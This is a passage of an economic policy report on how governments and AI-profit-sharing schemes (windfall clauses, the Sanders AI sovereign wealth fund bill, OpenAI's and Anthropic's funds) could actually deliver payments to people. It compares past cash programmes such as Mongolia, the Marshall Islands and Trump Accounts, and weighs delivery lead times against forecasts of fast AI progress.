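In Mongolia's 2008 election, the two main parties competed by promising voters mining money. One promised every citizen 1 million tugriks and the other 1.5 million, about $1,300. For a population of 2.7 million, the larger promise came to about 4 trillion tugriks, roughly three-fifths of that year's national income.

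Delivering the money was the easy part for Mongolia, which gives its citizens identity numbers at birth and had been paying a benefit for nearly all children since 2006. Parliament created a Human Development Fund in November 2009, and the first payments to the whole population followed within months. Each person received 120,000 tugriks in 2010 and then 21,000 a month until the middle of 2012. The total, about 500,000 tugriks, was a third of the larger promise.

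Even the smaller sum was more than the country could afford. Oyu Tolgoi, the copper mine politicians had counted on, exported nothing until 2013. The government relied on advances from mining companies against future taxes and coal sales. It ended the universal payments in 2012. Commodity prices then fell, and in 2017 Mongolia needed a rescue package of about $5.5 billion, arranged with the International Monetary Fund.

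Mongolia also allotted each citizen 1,072 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state coal company that the government intended to list on foreign stock exchanges. The listing was repeatedly delayed, and people waited until about the start of 2021 for their first dividend, some 96,000 tugriks (about $34). A state with a good register can distribute ownership quickly, but the owners may wait a decade for income they can spend.

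### Cheques across the atolls

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 42,000 people, began a national basic income in November 2025. Every resident citizen is entitled to about $200 every three months. The money comes from a trust fund set up under an agreement with the United States. The fund held more than $1.3 billion at the launch. Paying 42,000 people $800 a year would cost at most $34 million, or 2.6% of the fund, so the programme has a much sounder financial basis than Mongolia's did.

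The population is small enough for officials to register people in person, but it is spread over about two dozen inhabited atolls and islands, some days from the capital by boat. Bank branches and reliable internet are scarce outside the two main towns. The government therefore let people choose between a bank deposit, a cheque and a phone wallet that holds a digital currency backed by American government bonds.

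About 60% of recipients took the first payment as a bank deposit, and nearly all the rest took a cheque. Only around a dozen people used the wallet. That is a discouraging start for a tool meant for remote islands, but one payment is too little to judge it by. People may switch to the wallet if cheques arrive late or are hard to cash. The programme took about 20 months to prepare after the US Congress approved the funding in March 2024.

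### Opening accounts for 70 million American children

In July 2025 the United States created Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children under 18. The money normally stays in funds that track the American stock market until the year the child turns 18. US citizens born from 2025 to 2028 also qualify for a $1,000 seed payment from the Treasury. The programme first required parents to sign up and later enrolled children automatically, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two methods.

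Roughly one in ten eligible children had a Trump Account by mid-September 2026, more than two months after the accounts went live on 4 July. About 73.4 million children were eligible. The Social Security Administration (2026) counted six million enrolled just before the launch. Later in July, *Treasury Announces Frank Bisignano to Lead Next Phase of Trump Accounts Expansion* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026) reported sign-ups from more than 6.5 million families. In mid-September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the figure at 7 to 8 million.

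The Treasury estimated that enrollment would have stalled at about 50% under an opt-in system. It had initially ruled out automatic enrollment, partly because tax law restricts who can see tax return information. Almazora (2026) explains in *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts* how new rules in September avoided this restriction. The Treasury placed the children's accounts in one trust that invests the money together, so the trustee can trade without handling each child's tax data. The Treasury acts for the child until a parent takes over.

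On 1 October the Treasury announced that it had opened more than 60 million accounts, one for every eligible child with a Social Security number who did not already have an account (Newsroom America, *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts*, 2026). This raised the total from under 10 million to nearly 70 million. The government already held the children's Social Security numbers but had lacked a lawful way to use its records.

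However, a parent or guardian must claim the account before they can manage it or relatives and employers can pay in. They claim it by proving their identity and their relationship to the child in an app or on a website. To get the $1,000 seed, they must both claim the account and formally request the money. The Treasury can't make that request for them.

About a week after the automatic enrolment, a Treasury lawyer said parents had claimed roughly 164,000 of the 60 million new accounts, or 0.3%, a figure cited in Paudel's *60 million children got Trump Accounts* (2026). Claims were still slow two months later. By early December, about 1.7 million children had received the seed deposit, a quarter of those who qualified, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026).

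The automatic accounts had done little by then to increase seed payments. Greene (2026) reported in *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts* that the government had deposited $1.3 billion in seed money by 8 October, or $1,000 for each of 1.3 million children. Over the next two months, the number of children who had received seed money rose by about 400,000, while the number of accounts grew sevenfold.

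Michael Dell, the founder of the computer company, and Susan Dell promised $250 through the same accounts to each of 25 million children aged 10 or under who were born too early for the seed and live in areas where the median income is below $150,000. Nobody had to claim this money before it arrived, and by 10 November, 40 days after the automatic enrolment, it was in the accounts of almost 25 million children.

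| | Federal seed | Dell gift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | $1,000 | $250 |
| What a parent must do before the deposit | Claim the account and request the money | Nothing |
| Children with the money in their account | About 1.7 million | Almost 25 million |
| Share of those it was meant for | About 25% | Nearly all |

The smaller payment reached about 15 times as many children as the seed, which is four times as large. The two groups differ in age and family income, but those differences can't plausibly explain a gap this wide, since the larger seed gave parents of newborns more reason to act. The delay comes from a rule that requires a parent to request the money, not from a failure of records or software, and Congress could change that rule.

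In late November Michael Dell said that over 90% of the Dell money was still unclaimed, meaning that parents had not taken control of the accounts holding it. Primack (2026), in *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly*, suggests three reasons for this: many parents have not heard of the accounts, which the Treasury does not seem to have advertised; the president's name puts some people off; and the app requires a lot of clicks, photographs and sensitive information. A September survey by Commonwealth, which EconoTimes also cites, found that 55% of eligible parents knew about the accounts but only 5% had opened one, so lack of awareness can't be the whole explanation.

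Some parents who signed up also had to wait for the seed money. In July the Treasury said most families got it within one or two days, but some parents told reporters they had heard it would take weeks (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Millions have signed up for Trump Accounts*, 2026).

Claims may increase in early 2027, when most of the big tax-filing services will offer the accounts as part of a return. This will be much less help to parents who don't file, the group the stimulus payments often missed.

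### One SpaceX share per child

The September rules also let charities and governments put shares in American companies into the accounts. Donors can choose a group of at least 5,000 children by birth year and area, or give to everyone. On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk promised every child in America one share in SpaceX, his rocket company. Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, valued the gift at roughly $10.8 billion.

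On 25 November the promise doubled to two shares, one from the company and one from Musk. The share price had fallen about 13% by then (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*), and two shares were worth about $255 that day. The company's share is due in December and Musk's in June 2027, when a restriction on selling or transferring his own stock ends.

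Elon Musk's promised gift of a SpaceX share to every child in America each year would have been close to impossible to deliver two years earlier, because no list of children's investment accounts existed. SpaceX doesn't need cash for the gift because it can create new shares. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, calculates that creating about 70 million would reduce existing shareholders' stakes by about 0.5%.

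The shares may not reach every child, because SpaceX says they will go to "currently active" accounts and has not said whether those include unclaimed ones. If they do, the gift of two shares each would be worth nearly $18 billion. If only 12 million accounts counted, a round figure slightly above the number parents had opened or claimed, the gift would be worth about $3 billion and would miss more than four-fifths of the children.

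Parents claimed nearly a million accounts over the Thanksgiving weekend, about six times as many as in the first week of October. They claimed 250,000 of them in one day. Primack attributes the claims largely to the promised SpaceX shares. Still, the weekend's total was less than 2% of the number of accounts opened automatically. Germany's government expects a similar rush once it has a direct payment to announce.

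Families generally can't sell donated shares for five years, or until the account's growth period ends if that comes sooner, so the shares can't help with this year's rent. A parent who had lost a job to AI would own nothing new, and the child would hold two shares whose price might fall. Musk has also promised another share every year but hasn't said how that would work.

### Preparation time and payment time

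In these programmes officials spent far longer getting ready than paying.

| | Preparation | Once payments began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alaska, 2026 | Nine months from the opening of applications | Two main payment dates, three weeks apart |
| Iran, 2010 | About 11 months from the law | About 80% of people covered on the first day |
| Mongolia, 2010 | A few months from the law, with existing records | Nearly everyone, in instalments |
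| Marshall Islands, 2025 | About 20 months from approval of the money | Bank deposits for about 60%, cheques for nearly all the rest |
| Trump Accounts, 2026 | 12 months from the law to launch, 15 to automatic enrolment | A quarter of eligible children had the seed after five months |

These figures don't all start from the same point, and they are best read as how long governments take when there is no emergency.

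Once a payment system exists, a government can quickly send a new payment through it. In November 2019 Iran raised petrol prices overnight and promised a new monthly payment to about 60 million people. The first money arrived within three days, through accounts the state had been using since 2010. The price rise still set off nationwide protests, which security forces put down with hundreds of deaths. In April 2020 Iran used the same accounts to lend money to households during the pandemic and deducted the repayments from their monthly transfers. Alaska's 2026 energy payment added $200 to a dividend the state was already sending and required no second application.

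None of this makes the money itself more secure. Alaska's constitution has protected the Permanent Fund's principal since 1976, and the state saved for about five years before it paid anyone, so the fund has survived several collapses in the oil price. The constitution does not protect the dividend, so legislators could cut it. Iran's payments had no fund behind them, and the law did not require them to rise with prices. Such a rule would be easy to write, but the government would then need revenue that grew as fast as prices.

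A list of recipients also goes out of date if nobody uses it. Britain opened a Child Trust Fund for every child born between September 2002 and early 2011, with at least £250 from the state in most cases, and chose an account for families who didn't choose one themselves. Paudel reports that of about 3.8 million accounts that have matured since 2020, around 827,000 were unclaimed in September 2026, with an average of £2,310 in each. The state knew from the start whose money it was, but families moved and lost the letters. Alaskans have to give the state a current address every year to get the next dividend, so the yearly application that makes the dividend slow also keeps the list current. Israel has paid into a savings plan for each child every month since 2017, and the state puts the money in a default fund when parents don't choose one, as happened for about a third of children born in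 2023.

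## Who would pay people under windfall clauses and AI wealth funds

Alaska, Iran and Mongolia paid their own populations, using their own officials and records. Plans to share AI profits focus on how companies would hand over the money and contain much less about how it would reach people.

The best-known plan predates the present AI boom. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that AI firms sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. A firm might agree because the expected cost is low while such profits are unlikely. The report puts that cost at about $650 million for a firm with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, discounting future payments by 10% a year.

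### How the clause sets the amount

The amount a firm would pay depends on its yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits of at least 1% of gross world product as a windfall. Their example formula has four brackets.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
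| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The brackets work like income tax bands. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a firm always keeps more money when its profit rises.

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). They chose the profit figure for ease of illustration.

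- On the first $268 billion, the firm owes nothing.
- On the next $2.412 trillion, it owes 1%, or $24.12 billion.
- On the last $2.32 trillion, it owes 20%, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit. The United Nations expects the world to have about 10 billion people in 2060, so an equal payment would be about $49 each for the year. With today's population of roughly 8.3 billion, it would be $59. These sums are in 2010 dollars, and American prices have risen by about half since then, so they would be worth about $75 to $90 now. That is more than twice what Togo's pandemic programme paid its average recipient, but too little to replace wages.

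Paying 10 billion people $1,000 a year would take $10 trillion. Under the same formula, a single firm would have to earn about $37 trillion, or 14% of world output, to owe that much. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any signatory earning more than 10% of world output, though several large signatories could pay in together. The same money would provide more per person if it went only to poor people. Around 800 million people now live below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, and $488 billion would give each of them about $600.

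### Three possible distributors

A windfall clause needs a distributor, the body that receives the money and passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues write that they "will not offer a full blueprint for distribution", but they sketch three possibilities in an appendix.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would make grants to organisations, so it would not need a list of people to pay. Experts in fields such as public health and economics would choose the projects that did the most good for their cost. To prevent corruption, more than one manager would have to approve each grant, and managers could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own country. The fund could also give an outside body the right to sue managers who misused the money.

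The Windfall Trust is the only sketch that resembles a universal payment. Every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary. The trustees could pay money out or invest it for people not yet born, and there could be several trusts in different countries, so that the firm could stop paying one that a government had seized. In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues postpone the question of how to create and run a trust for so many people, which covers almost the whole delivery chain. Beneficiaries could take the trustees to court, which might stop them from looting the fund but would be little help to someone whose $49 went to the wrong phone number.

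The AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to problems in areas such as health or infrastructure, and an oversight body would move money between the teams. One team might work on unemployment caused by automation, for example by paying people to study or help in their communities. That team would then have to track what each person had done, the task that made India's public works programme so hard to run.

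### The case for small early payments

The 1% bracket makes a signatory pay small amounts well before it earns a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues expect this to get the firm used to paying and make it harder to deny later that it meant to be bound. It would also push distributors to set up their procedures early, while little money is at stake and negotiators are more likely to argue about what works than about who gains.

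In 2018 only the oil producer Saudi Aramco had profits above 0.1% of world output. Apple, the most profitable technology company, was at about 0.06%. AI companies have since passed the threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned more than $150 billion before tax in 2025, when world output was about $117 trillion. Under the formula it would have owed roughly $400 million. No large AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause, so nobody has had to set up a distributor.

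A sum like $400 million is about five cents for each person on earth, but it would pay $50 to each of Togo's 8 million people. Paying a whole country would test every step from identification to recourse. Spending the money on grants would be easier, but the distributor would learn nothing about paying people. Even at the top of the 1% bracket, the firm in the 2060 example would owe only $24 billion, or $2.40 per person, which in some places could cost more to deliver than it was worth. The argument for early payments is therefore sound for a grant-making fund, but it applies to a universal payment only if the contract requires the distributor to pay an entire population somewhere.

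Distributors would also need enough time to practise. A firm crosses the 1% bracket when its profits grow tenfold relative to the world economy, which O'Keefe and colleagues think is unlikely to happen suddenly. If the firm's profits doubled every year relative to the world economy, the crossing would take about three years and four months. Andhra Pradesh had moved only half its payments to smartcards after two years, and Togo's register of its whole population has taken more than six years.

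### Yelizarova's global dividend

In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova doubts that a windfall clause would raise the money, because firms can delay reaching the threshold by shifting, hiding or reinvesting their profits. Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, proposes a global fund that would make regular payments to individuals everywhere. The money could come from shares in AI companies, taxes, or charges on large firms that automate their workforce. The fund would start with the poorest communities and reach more people as it grew.

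Each person would have a legal claim to a share. Yelizarova contrasts Alaska's dividend, which legislators can cut, with payments by the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina. The tribe shares casino income among its members under tribal law, paying between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year, and holds children's shares in trust until they are adults. Members' claims are secure partly because the tribe keeps a roll of them. No such roll exists for the world's population, and Yelizarova does not say who should compile one, send out the payments or correct mistakes.

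Paying the poorest first would make each dollar do more good, but identity records and bank accounts are scarcest where they live. Paying everyone in a poor community, as GiveDirectly did in Kenyan villages, would at least spare officials from judging each household's poverty.

### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to make companies with more than $200 million a year in AI-related receipts hand half their stock to an American public fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund's value each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the country has about 340 million people.

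The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is 38 pages long. It sets out in detail how companies must issue the shares, who may sit on the seven-member commission that manages them, and how often the commission must publish its votes. Only one sentence covers paying people. It lets Congress use the 5%, less running costs, for direct payments and to ensure a decent standard of living, including health care, education and housing, "in such manner as Congress may provide".

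The bill would therefore not entitle anybody to $1,000. Congress would have to vote for the money, decide how much to pay in cash and define "the American people", which might not include permanent residents. It would also have to choose a register, an agency to make the payments and a way for people to appeal, because the bill names none of these. If Congress chose the IRS, the agency would again have trouble finding people who don't file tax returns.

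Finding the cash may be as hard as finding the people to pay. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mostly from company dividends. Large American companies typically pay out little more than 1% of their share value a year. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $200 a person. Zuckerman (2026) points out in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have struggled to turn a profit, so some AI companies may have nothing to pay out. Shareholders might also sue. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues warned that if the US government acquired company shares for such a fund, a court might treat this as a taking of property and order the government to pay compensation.

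The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed that as the last action in August. Fortune (2026) reported in June that it had no official cosponsors. Before the midterm elections, Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed by early January 2027, when the present Congress ends, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

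President Trump has also backed public ownership, proposing that the government take stakes in AI companies, but he has not given details. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather use the shares to fund Trump Accounts. Bessent's option has a practical advantage because the Treasury automatically opened accounts for most eligible children in October, although parents have yet to claim most of them. But the accounts would do little for displaced workers.

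### OpenAI's and Anthropic's funds

OpenAI published its own plan on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The company proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI. Its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Policymakers and companies would decide together where the initial money comes from.

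OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which introduces the plan, describes the ideas as intentionally early and exploratory. By June the company had received more than 400 responses. In July dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman had proposed giving 5% of OpenAI's equity to a US sovereign wealth fund. The stake would provide some of the money but not a system for paying people.

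Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went further on 18 October 2026. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to its own fund, subject to stockholders' approval. For every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline, the board may add another 2%. The fund might make large donations to non-profits or "direct distributions to specific populations", and Anthropic gives AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund could address.

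Zawya, a business news site, reported that a funding round earlier in 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion. At that price, a 5% stake is worth about $48 billion. If the fund sold the whole stake and shared out the proceeds, it could pay each American about $140 once, or each person on earth just under $6. The increases could matter more than the initial stake. If the baseline were $965 billion and the company's value rose by half, a 7% stake would be worth about $101 billion, more than double the value of the original stake.

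Anthropic's plan resembles two variations that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested, in which a firm gives shares instead of cash and owes more as its market value rises. Their version would be a binding contract with a separate distributor, whereas Anthropic's fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and the board can decline to add the extra shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported on 26 October that the recipients and governance were undecided and that stockholders still had to approve the plan.

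| | Who holds the list of people | Who pays them | Who corrects errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall Trust | Not settled | The trustees | Courts, if beneficiaries sue the trustees |
| Yelizarova's global dividend | Not settled | A global fund, by an unspecified route | Not settled, though each person would have a legal claim |
| Sanders bill | Left to Congress | Left to Congress | Left to Congress |
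| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not settled, but for citizens only | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Undecided, as are the recipients | Possibly the fund itself | Undecided |

The failure to specify who would make the payments is less serious in the American plans than in the global ones, which have no equivalent of the IRS to rely on. Congress could assign the job to the IRS, which paid most of the country within weeks in 2020 and 2021.

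### Paying everyone on earth

The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity, many of them children whose births nobody registered. Its latest Global Findex survey found that 79% of adults worldwide, and 75% in low- and middle-income countries, had a bank or mobile money account in 2024. About 1.3 billion adults had neither.

If a distributor paid adults through their existing accounts and sent children's money to their parents, about 1.7 billion people would get nothing at first, assuming families without accounts are of average size. The true figure would be lower if many children have one parent with an account and one without, and higher if the countries with the fewest accounts have the largest families. At $59 each, the unpaid money would total about $100 billion, and the distributor would have to decide how long to hold it for people it had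 not found.

Some of the gap would be fairly easy to close. About 900 million of the adults without accounts own a mobile phone, so mobile money could reach many of them where an operator offers it and they have the papers to register. More than half of them live in eight countries, including India, China, Pakistan and Nigeria, so a distributor could make a lot of progress through agreements with a few governments.

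Preventing duplicate payments across borders would be harder. A migrant may appear on the registers of two countries, while a refugee may appear on neither. A distributor would have to compare national registers to catch duplicates, and many governments would refuse to share theirs. The distributor could instead register people itself. Altman co-founded a company, now called World, partly with the idea of sharing AI wealth. It scans people's irises so that each person can sign up only once. By late 2025 it had verified around 17 million people, about 0.2% of the world's population. Kenya suspended its sign-ups in 2023, and a Kenyan court later ordered the company to delete the data it had collected there.

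Sanctions would also require an American company or trust to get the US government's permission before sending money to people in North Korea or Iran, even if it could identify them.

### Governments, charities or firms

Governments are the obvious choice to make the payments, because most already have a register and some way to pay people. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that distributors could pass the money to national governments if those governments would spend it more effectively. Officials would have little to work out if the payment were flat, and a country like Brazil or India could start with the accounts it used in 2020.

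A government distributing the money might steal it or leave out people it dislikes. Myanmar, for example, denies citizenship to most of its Rohingya minority, so a payment based on its list of citizens would miss people who badly need the money. A government might also cut its own benefits once the outside money arrived, leaving poor people no better off.

A distributor could release the money in stages and hire surveyors to ask a random sample of residents whether they had been paid. In India, household surveys uncovered both theft and successes that were missing from official figures. The distributor would have to be careful about paying governments by the number of names they submitted, because that would reward officials for inventing people. If it caught a government cheating, it would have to choose between continuing to pay and cutting payments, which might hurt residents. When Jharkhand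 cut deliveries to dishonest grain dealers, the dealers passed much of the shortage on to their customers.

Charities and aid agencies can work where the state is absent or hostile, but none operates near this scale. The World Food Programme, a United Nations agency and one of the largest distributors of humanitarian cash, paid about $3 billion to about 50 million people in 2023. The windfall example would distribute $488 billion, more than 160 times as much, to about 200 times as many people. Aid agencies also depend on governments for permission to work, and often for identity documents and phone networks.

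Banks, card companies and phone operators would be more useful than AI companies for paying people, because they already process payments. South Korea's card companies helped pay nearly every household in about five weeks by checking applicants against the government's list. AI companies have the money and hundreds of millions of users, so they could try to pay people directly, but one person can open several accounts, and the poorest people are the least likely to have an account.

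The most promising arrangement for a global payment is probably a similar division of work. Governments would supply the lists of recipients, private firms would move the money, and the distributor would pay for independent checks and for charities to reach people whom governments had left out. This arrangement would work best in countries that already pay their own citizens reliably. The hardest people to reach would be those in failed states and minorities whose governments won't let anyone else register them.

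### Grants and shares instead of cash

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a distribution plan should not consist only of cash for everyone. They cite GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which found that preventing malaria and treating children for parasitic worms did more good per dollar than giving people cash. People who receive cash also have little reason to spend it on things that benefit everybody, such as medical research. A universal payment also gives the same amount to people AI has harmed and people it has made rich.

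In 2024 GiveWell raised its estimate of the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly's main cash programme to three to four times its previous level, though it still rated the programme below the health programmes it recommends. The best grants would also use only a small part of a windfall. The World Health Organization estimates that the world spent about $4 billion fighting malaria in 2023, against a target of $8.3 billion. Closing that gap would take less than 1% of $488 billion. A distributor could fund every programme of this quality and still have most of the money left, so the case for grants is much stronger for the first few billion dollars than for the rest.

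Grants don't require a worldwide register, but they still require administrative capacity, because somebody has to hire nurses and get mosquito nets to villages. But a health worker on foot can often find a missed household, and doesn't need its bank details or have to worry much about giving it a net twice.

The case for shares is that if AI companies replace a large part of the workforce, their owners should do very well, so workers who lost their jobs would still gain from any stock they owned. O'Keefe and colleagues add that shares could help the companies too. A company that has promised part of its future profits may struggle to raise capital, and it could avoid this by giving the distributor shares that rank behind those of new investors.

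Handing shares to individuals has gone badly before. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Yelizarova writes that people who needed cash and knew little about markets sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which she attributes to its public education campaigns and steadier economy. A ban on selling would protect people from bad bargains, but Mongolians who received coal shares waited about a decade for income they could spend.

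Individual ownership is also harder to administer than a single cash payment. The list of owners has to be right every year, and officials must record deaths, settle inheritances and add newborn children. A common fund that keeps the shares and pays everyone the same dividend has no inheritances to settle, since each person's claim ends at death. The simplest arrangement is to pay nobody directly, as Norway does. Its oil fund holds more than $2 trillion, over $390,000 for each citizen by Zuckerman's figures, and Norwegians benefit through the government's budget. This works because Norway already has good public services to spend the money on.

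### Whether private distributors would be legitimate

A distributor with $488 billion a year would control more than twice what rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. Critics can fairly ask why a few trustees or company directors should decide who gets the money. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that measures passed by democratic institutions are often more legitimate, and say that everyone affected should have some voice in the spending. They suggest that people might elect some of the decision-makers, that international organisations could have a role, or that individuals could have the right to challenge the managers in court. But a worldwide election, like a worldwide payment, would need a list of people that does not exist.

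The donors' interests strengthen the objection. O'Keefe and colleagues present the clause to firms partly as protection against heavy taxes and expropriation, because people who expect to benefit from a company's success will want their government to leave it alone. They also suggest that the grant-making fund could require recipients to publicise their link with the firm. Zuckerman similarly objects that national AI wealth funds may protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A government whose citizens receive a yearly cheque from AI profits would find it hard to do anything that reduced those profits.

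The authorities can also refuse a company's money. During the development of the atomic bomb, the Belgian firm Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made a fortune from uranium in the Congo. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money for social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to how much the company had earned.

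The strongest reply to the legitimacy objection is that a private distributor, even one that answers to nobody in particular, might be the only one willing to pay people outside the countries where AI companies are based, such as a farmer in Togo. National taxes mostly benefit the nation that collects them, and O'Keefe and colleagues thought in 2020 that a tax to share AI profits across the world was not politically feasible. The later proposals support this view, since neither the Sanders bill nor OpenAI's fund would pay anyone in Togo.

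O'Keefe and colleagues would let an independent body rule that the clause had been replaced if one or more governments introduced a fair and well-designed global tax on windfall profits. Until then, a contract could at least keep the donor separate from the distributor and require the distributor to publish its coverage by country, so that outsiders could see whom it had failed to pay.

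## Whether payments could keep pace with a fast AI takeoff

Most plans for sharing AI wealth leave the question of how to deliver payments until later. That is reasonable if AI changes the economy over decades, but risky if it does so within a year or two, as some forecasters now expect.

### How fast AI is moving

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts for advanced AI sharply earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather have it without any human researchers than have the best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

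Their biggest reason is a study of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on a combined set of tests about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

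Both numbers are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the overall speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the tests are produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The public version of the report also omits the evidence for METR's view that growth in computing power doesn't explain the change.

The group's assessments and forecasts have also moved a lot. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates only slightly earlier, and even its most aggressive model gave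 less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November. Because these forecasts can shift this far in three months, they could also shift back.

Google's evidence suggests a slower pace. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. About seven weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI helps with many parts of the work without yet shortening the whole process much.

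If Lifland and colleagues are right, governments have less than 13 months before the end of 2027. Past programmes suggest what they could do in that time.

| Task | How long it took |
| --- | --- |
| Send a new payment through a system already in use | 3 days (Iran, 2019) |
| Raise an existing benefit | 17 days (Universal Credit, 2020) |
| Start paying people already on file | 14 days (United States, 2020) |
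| Open a wage subsidy based on payroll records | 31 days (Britain, 2020) |
| Prepare a universal payment without an emergency | 11 months (Iran) to 20 months (Marshall Islands) |
| Move half of payments to a new system | 2 years (Andhra Pradesh) |
| Register a whole population | More than 6 years (Togo) |

A government could carry out any of the measures in the first four rows after the trouble had started, but it would need to have begun the last two beforehand.

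### Why job losses may come later

Workers don't lose their jobs as soon as AI can do them, because firms first have to buy the AI, reorganise work around it and decide whom to keep. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, September 2026) describes AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. It attributes this to slow adoption and the need for other investments, and notes that productivity often dips before a new technology raises it.

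Job data available in early 2026 showed the same lag. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, though they found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into those occupations. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs.

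The lag gives governments more time than the capability forecasts alone suggest, but it might shrink, because AI that could do all white-collar work could also help firms reorganise.

Income can also disappear without anyone being laid off. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fall in workers' share of income need not raise unemployment, since some people may accept work at almost any wage. Unemployment insurance usually wouldn't help someone whose full-time pay had halved, and it wouldn't cover a graduate who never gets a first job, because the graduate hasn't lost one.

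### What each month of delay costs

A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Suppose *D* more workers lose their income every month, each had earned *w* a month, and payments begin after *L* months. At month *t*, *D* × *t* people are without wages, so they are missing *D* × *w* × *t* a month between them. Adding this up from the first job loss to the first payment gives

missed wages = *D* × *w* × *L*² / 2

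With *D* = 500,000 and *w* = $4,000, the results are as follows.

| Months until payments start | People without wages by then | Wages missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 million | $1 billion |
| 3 | 1.5 million | $9 billion |
| 6 | 3 million | $36 billion |
| 9 | 4.5 million | $81 billion |
| 12 | 6 million | $144 billion |

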